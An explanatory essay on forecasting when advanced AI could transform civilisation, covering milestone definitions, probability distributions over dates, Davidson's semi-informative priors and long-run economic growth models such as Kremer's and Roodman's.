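# How quickly advanced AI could transform civilisation: timelines, base rates and reference periods

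## What is being forecast, and what is a reference period?

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting means estimating when AI will reach stated levels of ability, and when society will change as a result. People have made such estimates since the field began in the 1950s. Governments, investors and AI companies now use them to plan, although the predicted dates range from 2027 to the next century.

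Some of that spread comes from disagreement about how fast the technology is moving. But forecasters also have different events in mind and treat different periods of history as normal. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, that definitions account for only part of the disagreement, because people with similar training, in the same organisations, looking at the same data, still reach very different forecasts.

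### The milestones

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined the term roughly this way while setting priorities for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The definition does not specify how the AI works. A system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might qualify even if it could do little else.

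The Industrial Revolution is a demanding comparison. Open Philanthropy later charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was much larger than anything around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, some writers use the term for smaller changes, on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine. Someone who expects the smaller change by 2032 therefore doesn't necessarily disagree with someone who expects the larger one by 2060.

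Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a level of ability, roughly that of an AI that can do almost everything a human mind can, but more precise definitions differ. OpenAI's mission statement speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites this alongside press reports that, under an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI achieves AGI only when it develops systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, instead requires the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and scores OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Such scores are hard to turn into dates because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a system that beats humans in 80% of domains may be very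 close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model of AI progress, mostly replaces the term AGI with narrower milestones. One is the Automated Coder, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines as AI for which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Under this hypothetical test, the AI without the engineers must be worth at least as much as the engineers without the AI.

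AI research involves writing code, but also deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results, a skill called research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher has research taste as well as coding ability. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Both milestones concern work inside an AI company, and either could be reached while AI is still poor at law or sales.

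Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project makes this more exact with another thought experiment. If a TED-AI were placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once, since there may not be enough chips. The test excludes in-person jobs such as plumbing and nursing.

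Superintelligence lies beyond that, but authors differ on how far. In the AI Futures Project's definition, the gap between the AI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older definition, which Karnofsky quotes, only requires an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human performance in virtually all domains of interest. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, compares the machine with large organisations of people. This may well be a harder standard to meet, because a firm of ten thousand can do a lot that its best employee can't.

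Forecast dates can also change a lot when the wording changes but the underlying event hardly does. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Sarma and colleagues suggest at one point that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. That seems doubtful, since "automatable" describes what machines could do, and it is hard to see which occupation could not be automated by machines that were better at every task. Elsewhere they attribute the 69-year gap to the way the questions were framed, which is a more plausible explanation.

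### From a capable system to a changed society

The time until AI transforms society has two parts, the wait for a capability and the time from that capability to a changed society. Sarma and colleagues divide the second part into deployment, when people build the capability into widely used products and workflows, and the onset of transformation, when productivity, jobs or national security start to shift on a large scale. Computer scientists mostly forecast the capability, while economists mostly forecast the transformation. So a researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be correct.

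Agreement on a date can also hide disagreement about how events will unfold. Suppose two people both expect a transformed economy in 2045. One expects capable AI in 2030, followed by fifteen years of slow adoption. The other expects capable AI in 2043, followed by two years of upheaval. A system that could do most office work in 2031 would be strong evidence against the second forecast but consistent with the first.

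The time a new technology takes to spread and change the economy has varied. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 100 million users within two months of its launch, although signing up for a chatbot requires far less change than reorganising a factory. Very capable AI might also shorten the process by helping with its own deployment.

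The term "transformative AI" can refer to an effect on the world or to a capability. Karnofsky's rough definition is about the effect. His more detailed one also includes AI that could do the tasks behind most of the full-time jobs of 2016 at about human cost, and a lab could have such a system before anything outside had changed. Open Philanthropy's forecast of at least a 10% chance by 2036 was about something in between, developments that would more or less lock in an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Open Philanthropy compares this to 1810, by which time the Industrial Revolution's eventual effects may have been all but certain even though most of them were still to come.

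The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes a darker version of that intermediate date, a "Point of No Return" after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He finds that people also measure the time to AI's first impact on the physical world, to AI taking over AI research, and to everyone's death. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people often make together: that AI will soon automate the work of improving AI, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that the world will change radically very shortly afterwards. Someone who accepts the first claim can still doubt that such radical change will follow so soon.

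### A timeline is a distribution

In this field a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated milestone arrives. Headlines reduce it to a single year, usually the median, which is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened. The reduction hides a lot. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Eli Lifland's dates were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. Their medians were about two years apart and their 90% dates about forty. (The group has since moved its forecasts earlier.)

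The median is also easy to confuse with the most likely year. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took that year to be the median forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. The median is later because the distribution has a long tail, since the event could happen decades from now but can't happen before today.

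Forecasts are usually conditional as well. The AI Futures Project's latest dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone who expects governments to slow development could forecast a later year while agreeing with all of the project's technical judgements.

Medians also don't simply add up. Suppose the wait for capable AI and the time from then until society changes are independent, and each has a constant chance of ending each year and a median of ten years. The median total time is then about 24 years, not 20.

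Genewein and colleagues warn that under exponential growth, uncertainty widens so fast that a median may be of little use for decisions. But the level reached by a given date is far more uncertain than the date when a given level is reached. They estimate that effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in software efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. If the true figure were sixfold, the total after ten years would be about 165 times smaller, but it would reach the level originally expected in year ten less than three years late. Dates are more certain in this way at least while growth continues and somebody knows which level matters, but nobody knows which level matters for AGI.

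### Priors, reference classes and base rates

A forecaster needs a starting probability, called the prior, before looking at the specific evidence. One common way to get it is to gather past cases that resemble the event (the reference class) and count how often or how fast the event happened among them (the base rate). In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gives the example of a founder who says "My startup is going to be the next Google." The reference class is start-ups, perhaps millions of them, and the base rate is close to zero. The founder may still be right, but has to explain what makes this company different.

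How much evidence it takes to conclude that transformative AI is near depends on the prior. Suppose some piece of evidence is twenty times as likely if transformative AI is near as if it isn't. A person who starts at 1% should move to about 17%, and a person who starts at 10% should move to about 69%, even though both interpret the evidence the same way.

With AI, people disagree about which cases belong in the reference class. Williams starts from the premise that crazy things rarely happen, so claims of the largest and fastest transformation in history need extraordinary evidence. In a 2016 essay, Karnofsky counts past transitions on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions and finds two in about 10,000 years, one of them within the past 300 or so. Even within that class, the base rate depends on the years counted. Two transitions in 10,000 years is a rate of 2% per century,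 while one in 300 years is about 33%. The higher figure is suspect because it rests on a single event and a period that starts just before it, but the lower one treats a breakthrough as equally likely in the Stone Age and the age of computers.

### The two uses of a reference period

A reference period, or anchor period, is the stretch of time someone uses to calculate a rate or measure the size of a change. For example, "progress since 2019" uses the years since 2019 as the baseline for a rate, while "a century of progress in a decade" uses a century to measure how large the change is.

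An invented example shows how the choice of baseline can change a forecast date. Suppose everyone agrees that a measure of AI ability stood at 1 at the start of 2019, 8 at the start of 2025 and 64 at the start of 2027. They also agree that something important happens when it reaches 4,096, which is six doublings above its 2027 level.

| Years taken as normal | Growth in those years | Doubling time | Date of reaching 4,096 |
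|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2027 | 8 to 64 | 8 months | start of 2031 |
| 2019 to 2027 | 1 to 64 | 16 months | start of 2035 |
| 2019 to 2025 | 1 to 8 | 24 months | start of 2039 |

The last row shows the forecast of someone who regards the final two years as a temporary spurt. In each case the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings left, log₂(threshold ÷ present value), so the gap between forecasts widens as the threshold gets further away. If the threshold were twelve doublings away, the spread would grow from eight years to sixteen.

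Choosing a reference period means making a claim about which causes will last, as the AI Futures Project's work of December 2025 shows. Under Kokotajlo's settings, if the length of software tasks that AI can complete grew as a plain exponential, an Automated Coder would arrive in 2034. Using the faster doubling time of the most recent period moved the date to 2030. Kokotajlo leaned against relying on the faster rate, because AI companies had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and could not keep scaling it at that pace.

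When a century's progress is used as a yardstick, the amount of change it represents depends on which century is chosen. Output that grows by 2% a year multiplies by about 7.2 over a century, while output that grows by 0.1% a year multiplies by about 1.1. Fitting the faster century's growth into a decade would take growth of roughly 22% a year, but fitting in the slower century's would take only about 1%, which is below the faster century's ordinary rate. The definition of transformative AI uses the Industrial Revolution as a yardstick of this kind. A forecast can easily use both sorts of reference period at once, by taking its rate from the past two years and expressing the result as a multiple of the progress made in the twentieth century.

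### Why the date matters for preparation

If very capable AI is two or three years away, the measures that matter most are those people can carry out quickly, such as securing the labs and testing systems for dangerous capabilities before release. If it is twenty years away, research programmes and new institutions have time to mature, and governments can see what happens to jobs before choosing a remedy. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, argues for a very broad distribution instead of a short or long timeline, which means hedging against early arrival while also preparing for a later one. Mowshowitz similarly considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback should nothing dramatic happen that year. According to Ord, "short" meant ten to twenty years before ChatGPT, a range that many proponents of long timelines now give.

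## What do base rates say before any AI trend is consulted?

Researchers set out to build AGI in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI, and by the end of 2020 they had not succeeded. Someone who knew only this, and how long other ambitious projects have taken, could put a rough probability on success over the next few decades. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, calculates such a probability. Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned, once a year, how many people and how much computing power AI research is using and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing else about what AI systems can do.

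AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. So the forecast covers when that capability arrives, but not how long society would take to change afterwards.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Answering 100% would be rash after three sunrises. Laplace supposed that the sun has the same unknown chance p of rising each day, and began by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each sunrise then makes the high values of p more credible. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds works out as

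(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

This is the ordinary success rate, except that it includes one imaginary success and one imaginary failure from before the count began.

For AGI, each year is a trial, and by the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures and no successes. The chance of success in 2021 was therefore 1/66. Multiplying the chances of failure for the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 gives 65/81, or about 80%, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 20%.

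Davidson considers this much too high. Before any trials have taken place, the rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial. It is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month.

The rule treats the record of failure as the only reason for doubt, which is a weakness. Applied to a building that has stood for a month, it suggests that the building will last about another month. We expect it to last longer because we know how long other buildings have lasted.

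### Davidson's version

Davidson keeps Laplace's use of trials but replaces Laplace's starting point with a judgement based on similar cases, which is why the method is called "semi-informative". The forecaster has to choose what counts as a trial, when the record starts, how likely the first trial was to succeed, and how quickly failures should lower that estimate.

Write the first-trial probability as 1/N. In the simplest version, the chance of success in the next year, after n failed years, is

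1 ÷ (N + n).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. To get the chance of success within m more years, multiply the yearly chances of failure. Nearly everything cancels, leaving (N + n − 1) ÷ (N + n + m − 1) as the chance that all m years fail. The chance of success is therefore

m ÷ (N + n + m − 1).

With N at 300, as in Davidson's central estimate, and 64 failed years so far, the probability of AGI in the next sixteen years is 16/379, or 4.2%. A first-trial probability of 1/N implies an even chance of success within the first N − 1 years, so 1/300 implies a 50% chance of AGI within the first 299 years of effort and a 25% chance within the first century.

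The speed of updating depends on the number of "virtual successes", imaginary successes like the one in Laplace's rule. The formulas above assume one. With v of them, the chance for the next year is 1 ÷ (N + n/v). Suppose a forecaster starts at 1/100 and then sees fifty years of failure. The estimate falls to 1/150 with one virtual success and to 1/105 with ten. With a tenth of one, it falls to 1/600, although fifty failures are hardly surprising if the annual chance is 1%. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and within that range the choice makes little difference. Moving from 1 to 0.5 lowers the 4.2% to 3.6%.

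### Which past cases set the first-trial probability?

The first-trial probability makes much more difference. At 1/1,000 the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1.5%, and at 1/50 it is 12%. Davidson narrows the range with four reference classes. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson's shorter summary, gives each one's weight.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
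| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Some |
| Other high-impact technologies that research fields are now trying to build | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

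The evidence for the most heavily weighted class is a list of successes in a supplement, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*. Physicists didn't know about the electron in 1895 and had the standard model of particle physics by 1970. Biologists didn't know in 1927 that DNA carries genetic information, and by 1957 they understood how DNA, RNA and proteins are related. The examples took 78 years on average, which would suggest a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. But the list leaves out failures, and AGI may be harder than most of the examples. Davidson divides the estimate by three for the missing failures alone, and settles on 1/300 because a 25% chance of success in the first century "feels roughly right".

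Another problem has the opposite effect on the estimate, because several items on the list measure how long a technology took to spread. The entry for steam engines runs from 1712, when they went on sale, to 1860, when they supplied 80% of power in the United States. The entry for solar panels runs from 1881 to 2017, when they produced 2.6% of the world's electricity. But AGI as Davidson defines it arrives when the programs exist, however few people use them. Counting only the years to a working version would shorten the average and raise the first-trial probability, though it's hard to say by how much with so few cases.

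The class of transformative technologies contains the two events Karnofsky counted, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Davidson assumes that a transformative technology is more likely in a year with more technological progress, so a modern year counts for much more than a year in the Bronze Age. This gives a much higher rate than spreading the two events evenly over 10,000 years. The rate is an upper limit for AGI, because AGI can't be more likely than the arrival of at least one transformative technology.

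The reference class of other high-impact technologies is a reason not to set the probability of AGI too high. Davidson supposes that research fields in 2020 were pursuing about ten transformative technologies, and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a decade. If each had a first-trial probability well above 1/100, we should expect more breakthroughs than that. Mathematical conjectures have the best data, since someone has measured how long they stay open, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.

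Davidson settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 and says others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, likewise finds that the choice of reference classes makes a very large difference to the conclusions.

### When should the record start?

Davidson mostly counts from 1956. One could argue that nobody had a serious chance until computers were powerful enough, so earlier failures are weak evidence of how hard the problem is. Davidson's late alternative is 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a brain's. Another candidate is 2012, around the start of the current boom in deep learning (the use of large neural networks trained on data).

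Here is the chance of AGI within ten years from the start of 2026, using the formula above:

| First-trial probability | Record starts in 1956 (70 failed years) | Record starts in 2012 (14 failed years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 13.7% |
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 12.3% | 40% |

The choice of start date matters little if you expected AGI to take a long time. If you expected it to take around 300 years, seventy years without it are unsurprising, and dropping 56 of them barely changes your estimate. If you expected it to take around fifty years, seventy years without it count significantly against that estimate, and starting the record in 2012 removes most of that evidence.

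N and n appear in the formula only as a sum, so an earlier start has exactly the same effect as a more pessimistic prior. A first-trial probability of 1/106 with a 2012 start gives the same forecast as 1/50 with a 1956 start. This makes it risky to change the start date without reconsidering the first-trial probability. A first-trial probability for 2012 should reflect the field's prospects at that time, after decades of groundwork and decades of evidence that the problem is hard. Choosing 2012 also involves some hindsight, since the year stands out mainly because of what came after it.

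People have tried to automate their work for as long as there have been societies, so perhaps the record should start in 5000 BC. If every year counts equally, a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives only a 0.22% chance of AGI by 2036. But a year in antiquity brought far less technical progress than a modern one. When Davidson weights years by world population, world economic growth or growth in French income per person, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 trials. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 4% to 5%, compared with 8.9% when the record starts in 1956.

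### Counting researchers and computing power instead of years

Success is presumably more likely in a year when 20,000 people work on AI than in a year when ten do. Davidson therefore also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far.

Davidson assumes that each 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years has the same chance of producing AGI. If each researcher-year had the same chance instead, the field's fast growth would concentrate most of the probability in a period of about twenty years, which is far more precise than anyone's knowledge of the problem justifies. Using percentages allows for ideas getting harder to find, since going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 counts the same as going from 100,000 to 200,000. Davidson derives this approach from a standard economic model of research, in which a 1% rise in cumulative effort always raises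 the level of technology by the same percentage. Davidson also assumes that each 1% rise in the level of AI technology has the same chance of producing AGI.

If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, the number of trials per year is constant, and it is higher when growth is faster. Davidson takes 4.3% a year as typical, based on growth in the number of American researchers between 1930 and 2014. Estimates for AI range from 3% to 21%, and Davidson prefers 11%, the average growth in peer-reviewed AI papers over twenty years. At that rate, cumulative research grows about 2.5 times as fast, in logarithmic terms, as in a typical field, so each calendar year of AI research counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 failed years become 159, and the 16 years to 2036 become 40. With N at 300, the formula gives a probability of 40/498, or 8%, about double the 4.2% for calendar years.

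The probability doesn't rise by the full factor of 2.5 because the past failures count for more too. For the same reason, if the field grows at the same rate before and after 2020, the chance by 2036 can't exceed 16 out of 80, or 20%, however fast that rate is.

For computing power, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount used to develop any AI system so far. Davidson assumes that the price of computation falls a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036. He also assumes that spending on the largest training run rises from about $4.6 million, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, to $100 million in a conservative case or $100 billion in an aggressive one. Computing power then grows by a factor of about 2,000 in the conservative case and about 2 million in the aggressive one.

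To turn this into probabilities, Davidson estimates how much computing power is worth compared with research, using data from ImageNet, a test of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same score by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings, while cumulative research roughly doubled. One doubling of research is therefore worth about five doublings of computing power. This makes the sixteen years to 2036 equivalent to roughly 35 or 70 ordinary years of research, which gives a 7% or about 12% chance of AGI. Davidson raises the central estimate for computing power to 15% by also giving weight to a later start date and to estimates based on the computation done by brains and by evolution ("biological anchors").

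### The 2021 results

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more cumulative research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For an overall figure, Davidson gives each of the three definitions an initial weight of 30% and puts the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible, then shifts weight away from the definitions that gave AGI by 2020 the highest probability. The resulting probability of AGI is about 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and about 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). According to Epoch AI, the central estimate reaches 10% around 2044 and doesn't reach 50% this century.

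The lowest and highest estimates each combine several assumptions that shift the probability in the same direction. Getting 1% requires a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, no weight on computing power and a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. Getting 18% requires a first-trial probability of 1/100, mostly late start dates and $100 billion training runs.

The model gives some support to the argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long and failed, but only against very confident forecasts. With a record starting in 1956, it is hard to get a probability much above 15% by 2036. The failures give almost no support to very low forecasts, which come almost entirely from the initial assumption. With a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, the chance of success in sixteen years is 1.6% before any failures and 1.5% after 64 of them.

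A more optimistic starting assumption can even lower the forecast. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of being impossible and, if it is possible, a 1/10 chance of success on the first trial. By 2020, repeated failures have raised that 20% to 67%, and the forecast for 2036 is only 5.9%, lower than the 6.3% for someone who started at 1/100.

### Does AI research resemble a series of trials?

The basic model gives AGI a better chance in 1957, the first year, than in any later year, even though nobody could have built it then. It's also not obvious that "the probability of success on the first trial" means anything for a project like this. Davidson replies that the number is only a convenient way of stating a belief about a longer period. A forecaster can decide that the first century of effort had a 25% chance of success and work backwards to the first-trial probability. The resulting probability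 of AGI by 2036 will be practically the same whether a trial is a year or a month. A forecaster can also drop the trials and treat the formula as a probability distribution over how much effort AGI will take.

This seems right, but it means the central estimate depends largely on the 25%. Someone who finds 10% or 50% more natural will get a very different forecast from the same mathematics.

The model also treats each year as another trial with the same unknown chance of success, although research builds on itself. Davidson tests how much this matters by supposing that AGI requires several achievements, which makes success very unlikely in the early years and more likely later. If the chance of success in the first century stays at 25%, requiring two achievements raises the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%. A version in which the achievements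 must come in order agrees with the basic model to within a factor of two after about fifty years.

The agreement depends on not knowing how many steps are left. If three independent problems were still unsolved in 2020, even Laplace's generous rule would give each a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, and all three together only 0.8%. But independence is a very strong assumption. It implies that researchers who had solved 997 of 1,000 problems should be no more optimistic about the last three. If the same methods tend to solve the remaining obstacles to AGI, the combined chance is much closer to the forecast for a single problem. Deciding which case applies requires looking at what AI systems can do and why they fail, which the method excludes.

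Another objection is that the same reasoning would make any wild ambition look likely, including the alchemists' hope of turning lead into gold. Davidson replies that the inputs for alchemy would be different: a much longer record of failure, few people working on the problem, and a higher initial chance that the goal is impossible. That is a fair defence of the formula, but these inputs are also matters of judgement. Davidson concedes that such judgements may be too coarse to reflect a small change in the definition of AGI, which is a problem because much of the disagreement about dates involves definitions.

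The most serious limitation is that the model counts only success or failure. The 2021 figures leave out nearly all the evidence about actual AI systems, including what they can do, how quickly they are improving and what AI researchers expect. Davidson acknowledges this and offers the figures as a starting point to adjust. Where progress is measurable, as with the number of transistors on a chip, Davidson recommends extrapolating from those measurements instead.

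In 2021 Davidson expected this missing evidence to lower the near-term figures, because the systems of the time were so far from running a company or doing scientific research. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 cut the central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2021, and GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the AGI definition of Hendrycks and colleagues. In the calendar-year model, the years in which OpenAI released GPT-4 and GPT-5 count as two more failures, with the same effect on the forecast as any two years in the 1970s. The model's 2.6% for the ten years from 2026 therefore doesn't depend on how much progress AI research has made short of AGI.

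## Does the long record of economic growth point to a coming acceleration?

Davidson's priors treat AGI as something that either has or hasn't happened. Economic output, by contrast, is a quantity with estimates going back thousands of years, and its growth measures how fast society changes rather than what AI systems can do. Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by 20% to 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. If economic history gave strong reasons to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100, that would be evidence against transformative AI in Cotra's sense before then, however capable AI systems became.

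*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) examines whether history gives reason to expect "explosive" growth, defined as growth above 30% a year. The answer depends heavily on how much of the past a forecaster uses.

### A steady century and ten accelerating millennia

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.8% a year since 1870, and the Great Depression is the only large interruption. Extending that trend gives growth of about 2% a year until 2100. World output would grow slightly faster, because population is still rising and poorer countries are catching up.

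Over the last 10,000 years, world output has followed a very different path. At a growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, and the doubling time has fallen enormously:

| Growth per year | Doubling time | When world output first grew this fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 2,300 years | about 5000 BC |
| 0.3% | 231 years | about 1400 |
| 3% | 23 years | shortly after 1900 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | never |

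Growth took more than 6,000 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, then about 500 years to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If the pattern continued, it would reach 30% within decades.

No large economy has ever sustained growth much above 10% a year, even while copying technology from richer countries. This is a reason to doubt that growth will go much higher, but someone in 1700 could have used the same reasoning to wrongly rule out 3% growth, which nobody had seen at the time.

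Economists mostly forecast from the recent, steady period. In the most thorough survey Davidson found, the average forecast was that world income per person would grow 2.1% a year until 2100, and every respondent thought it at least 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%. The organisers had given them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 but none for earlier years.

### More people, more ideas

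*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) proposed a mechanism for the long acceleration. Any number of farmers can copy the design of a plough, so inventing it takes the same effort however many people benefit. If each person has the same chance of inventing something useful, whatever the population's size, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast.

Kremer combined this with the economist Thomas Malthus's assumption that, for most of history, better technology increased population rather than lasting income, because population grew until income fell back to its old level. More people had more ideas, which increased food production and so supported a larger population. The growth rate of population should then be proportional to its size.

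World population estimates fit this fairly well until recently. In Kremer's main regression, which starts a million years ago, each additional billion people is associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth. The regression implies 0.47% growth for the 900 million people alive in 1800, compared with a historical estimate of 0.58%. It implies 2.3% for the 4.45 billion alive in 1980, but actual growth over the next decade was 1.8%.

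Kremer also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have been further ahead when Europeans re-established contact around 1500. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their cities and elaborate calendars, and then by Australia. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and the last people on Flinders Island had died thousands of years earlier. The probability of five regions falling into this order by chance is 1 in 120.

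This is good evidence because it doesn't depend on accurate population figures for the Stone Age. Still, there are only five cases, and large regions may have had other advantages. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia did.

Kremer's fuller model also explains why the acceleration in population ended. Population can only grow so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, income per person rises, and at high incomes people have fewer children. In the richest countries, birth rates began to fall around 1880 even though incomes were rising, a change called the demographic transition. Extra output then made people richer but no longer increased the population, which broke the loop.

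### Why the curve reaches infinity

Economists can write the long acceleration as a single equation. If Y is world output,

dY/dt = aY^(1+b).

Dividing both sides by Y gives a growth rate of aY^b. When b is zero, the growth rate is constant, so growth is exponential. When b is above zero, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, which is called hyperbolic growth. In a comment on an essay by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, David Roodman of Open Philanthropy puts b at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. Kremer's result for population corresponds to a b of about 1.

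With b at 0.55, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next ones take 68, 47 and 32 years, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take about 315 years in total, so the equation implies that output becomes infinite within that time.

The date is easy to calculate. Under the equation, Y^(−b) falls by the same amount, ab, every year, and output becomes infinite when it reaches zero. The time remaining works out as

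1 ÷ (b × the current growth rate).

With b at 0.55, a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in 61 years if growth is now 3% a year, or in 26 years if it is 7%. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, however fast it grows.

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot applied this kind of equation to two thousand years of population estimates and predicted that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They were apparently joking, and population growth soon stopped following their curve. The growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

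No real economy can produce infinite output, so the equation must fail before the date when it predicts infinity. It could still be useful at lower levels of output, since many scientific theories work only within a certain range. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, points out that the mathematics assumes that inventions spread instantly. In reality people take time to adopt them, and any delay prevents output from becoming infinite, although it could still become very large. Natural resources might also run out. When Roodman added a resource that economic activity uses up, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed.

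Roodman treats the infinity as a sign that the growth process is unstable and may speed up dramatically or break down, which seems reasonable. The date at which the curve reaches infinity is a property of the fit, and nothing in particular has to happen in that year.

### Roodman's 2020 model

Roodman's data start in 10,000 BC, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each and world output was $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. The data end in 2019, when output was $73.6 trillion. Roodman's model adds random shocks to the growth equation. Each shock affects later growth by changing the size of the economy, so a plague can delay the acceleration by centuries and a lucky invention can bring it forward.

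Roodman ran 10,000 simulated histories from the same starting point, and actual output stayed mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. The timing of the explosion was very uncertain. The median date for output to reach infinity was 1527, but in one plotted run output exploded by 3000 BC, and in others it still hadn't by AD 5000. Starting from actual output in 2019 gives a much narrower range, with a median date for infinity of 2047 and a 95% range of sixteen years on either side. The median for the first year of 30% growth is 2043.

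That range includes random shocks and uncertainty about the fitted numbers, but not the possibility that the equation itself is wrong. Roodman tested the equation by fitting it to the data before each date and checking how well it predicted the next figure. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The figures for 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 were all between the 20th and 30th. If the equation were right, these percentiles would be scattered evenly. The Industrial Revolution was a sharper break than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

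### One curve or a few jumps?

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson describes the same history as a series of periods, each with a roughly constant growth rate. In his preferred version, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years, the farming economy doubled every 909 years, and the industrial economy will double every 6.3 years once the transition is complete. Each later economy grows more than a hundred times as fast as the one before.

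If the next growth mode is faster by a similar factor, the world economy would double about every two weeks. Hanson's final version (2000) suggests a new mode might appear within a century.

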